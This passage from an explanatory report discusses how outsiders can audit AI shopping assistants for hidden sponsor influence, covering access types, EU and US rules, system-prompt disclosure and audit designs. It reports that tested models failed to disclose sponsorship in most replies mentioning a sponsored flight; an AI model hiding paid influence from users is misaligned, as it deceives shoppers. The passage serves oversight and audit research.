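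| Training pipeline | Text, raters' verdicts, base model, reward model | Effect of each ingredient on the finished model, and the part that passes through the reward model | Wishes that nobody recorded, and contributions too small to detect at an affordable cost |

A type of access lower in the table doesn't always include the types above it. For example, anyone can download an open-weight model and trace how it handles a sponsor's line, but they won't learn from this whether a particular booking site uses such a line.

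Some rules now give outsiders more than the ability to query a system. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that this brings obligations to address systemic risks, including risks to online shoppers, to undergo independent audits, and to give researchers access to data. With logs alone, researchers would still face the problems of confounding and overlap described earlier, however many conversations the logs covered. The audits could achieve more if auditors could run experiments.

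Advertising rules mostly concern what the user sees. Wu and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission considers it deceptive to present a ranking as objective while hiding that payment affects it. The models they tested failed to disclose the sponsorship in an average of 65% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight. They could count these failures because they had arranged the sponsorship themselves. An outsider who reads a reply with no disclosure can't tell whether there was a sponsor to disclose.

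Disclosing system prompts would help with that. Neumann and colleagues report that some jurisdictions require AI vendors to disclose them for compliance, although most developers keep theirs confidential, partly to make it harder for users to get around safety measures. A disclosed prompt shows that a sponsor's line exists but not how much difference it makes. An auditor who also had API access to the same model could measure this by running the prompt with and without the line.

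That would still miss a sponsor's influence on the ranking program. For a site like the one in the example, the most useful thing an auditor could demand is a working copy of the product with separate switches for the line and the sponsor field, as in the earlier experiment. The company could supply one without exposing the model's weights or any customer's conversations. However, the auditor should also send the same questions to the live site and check that the answers match.
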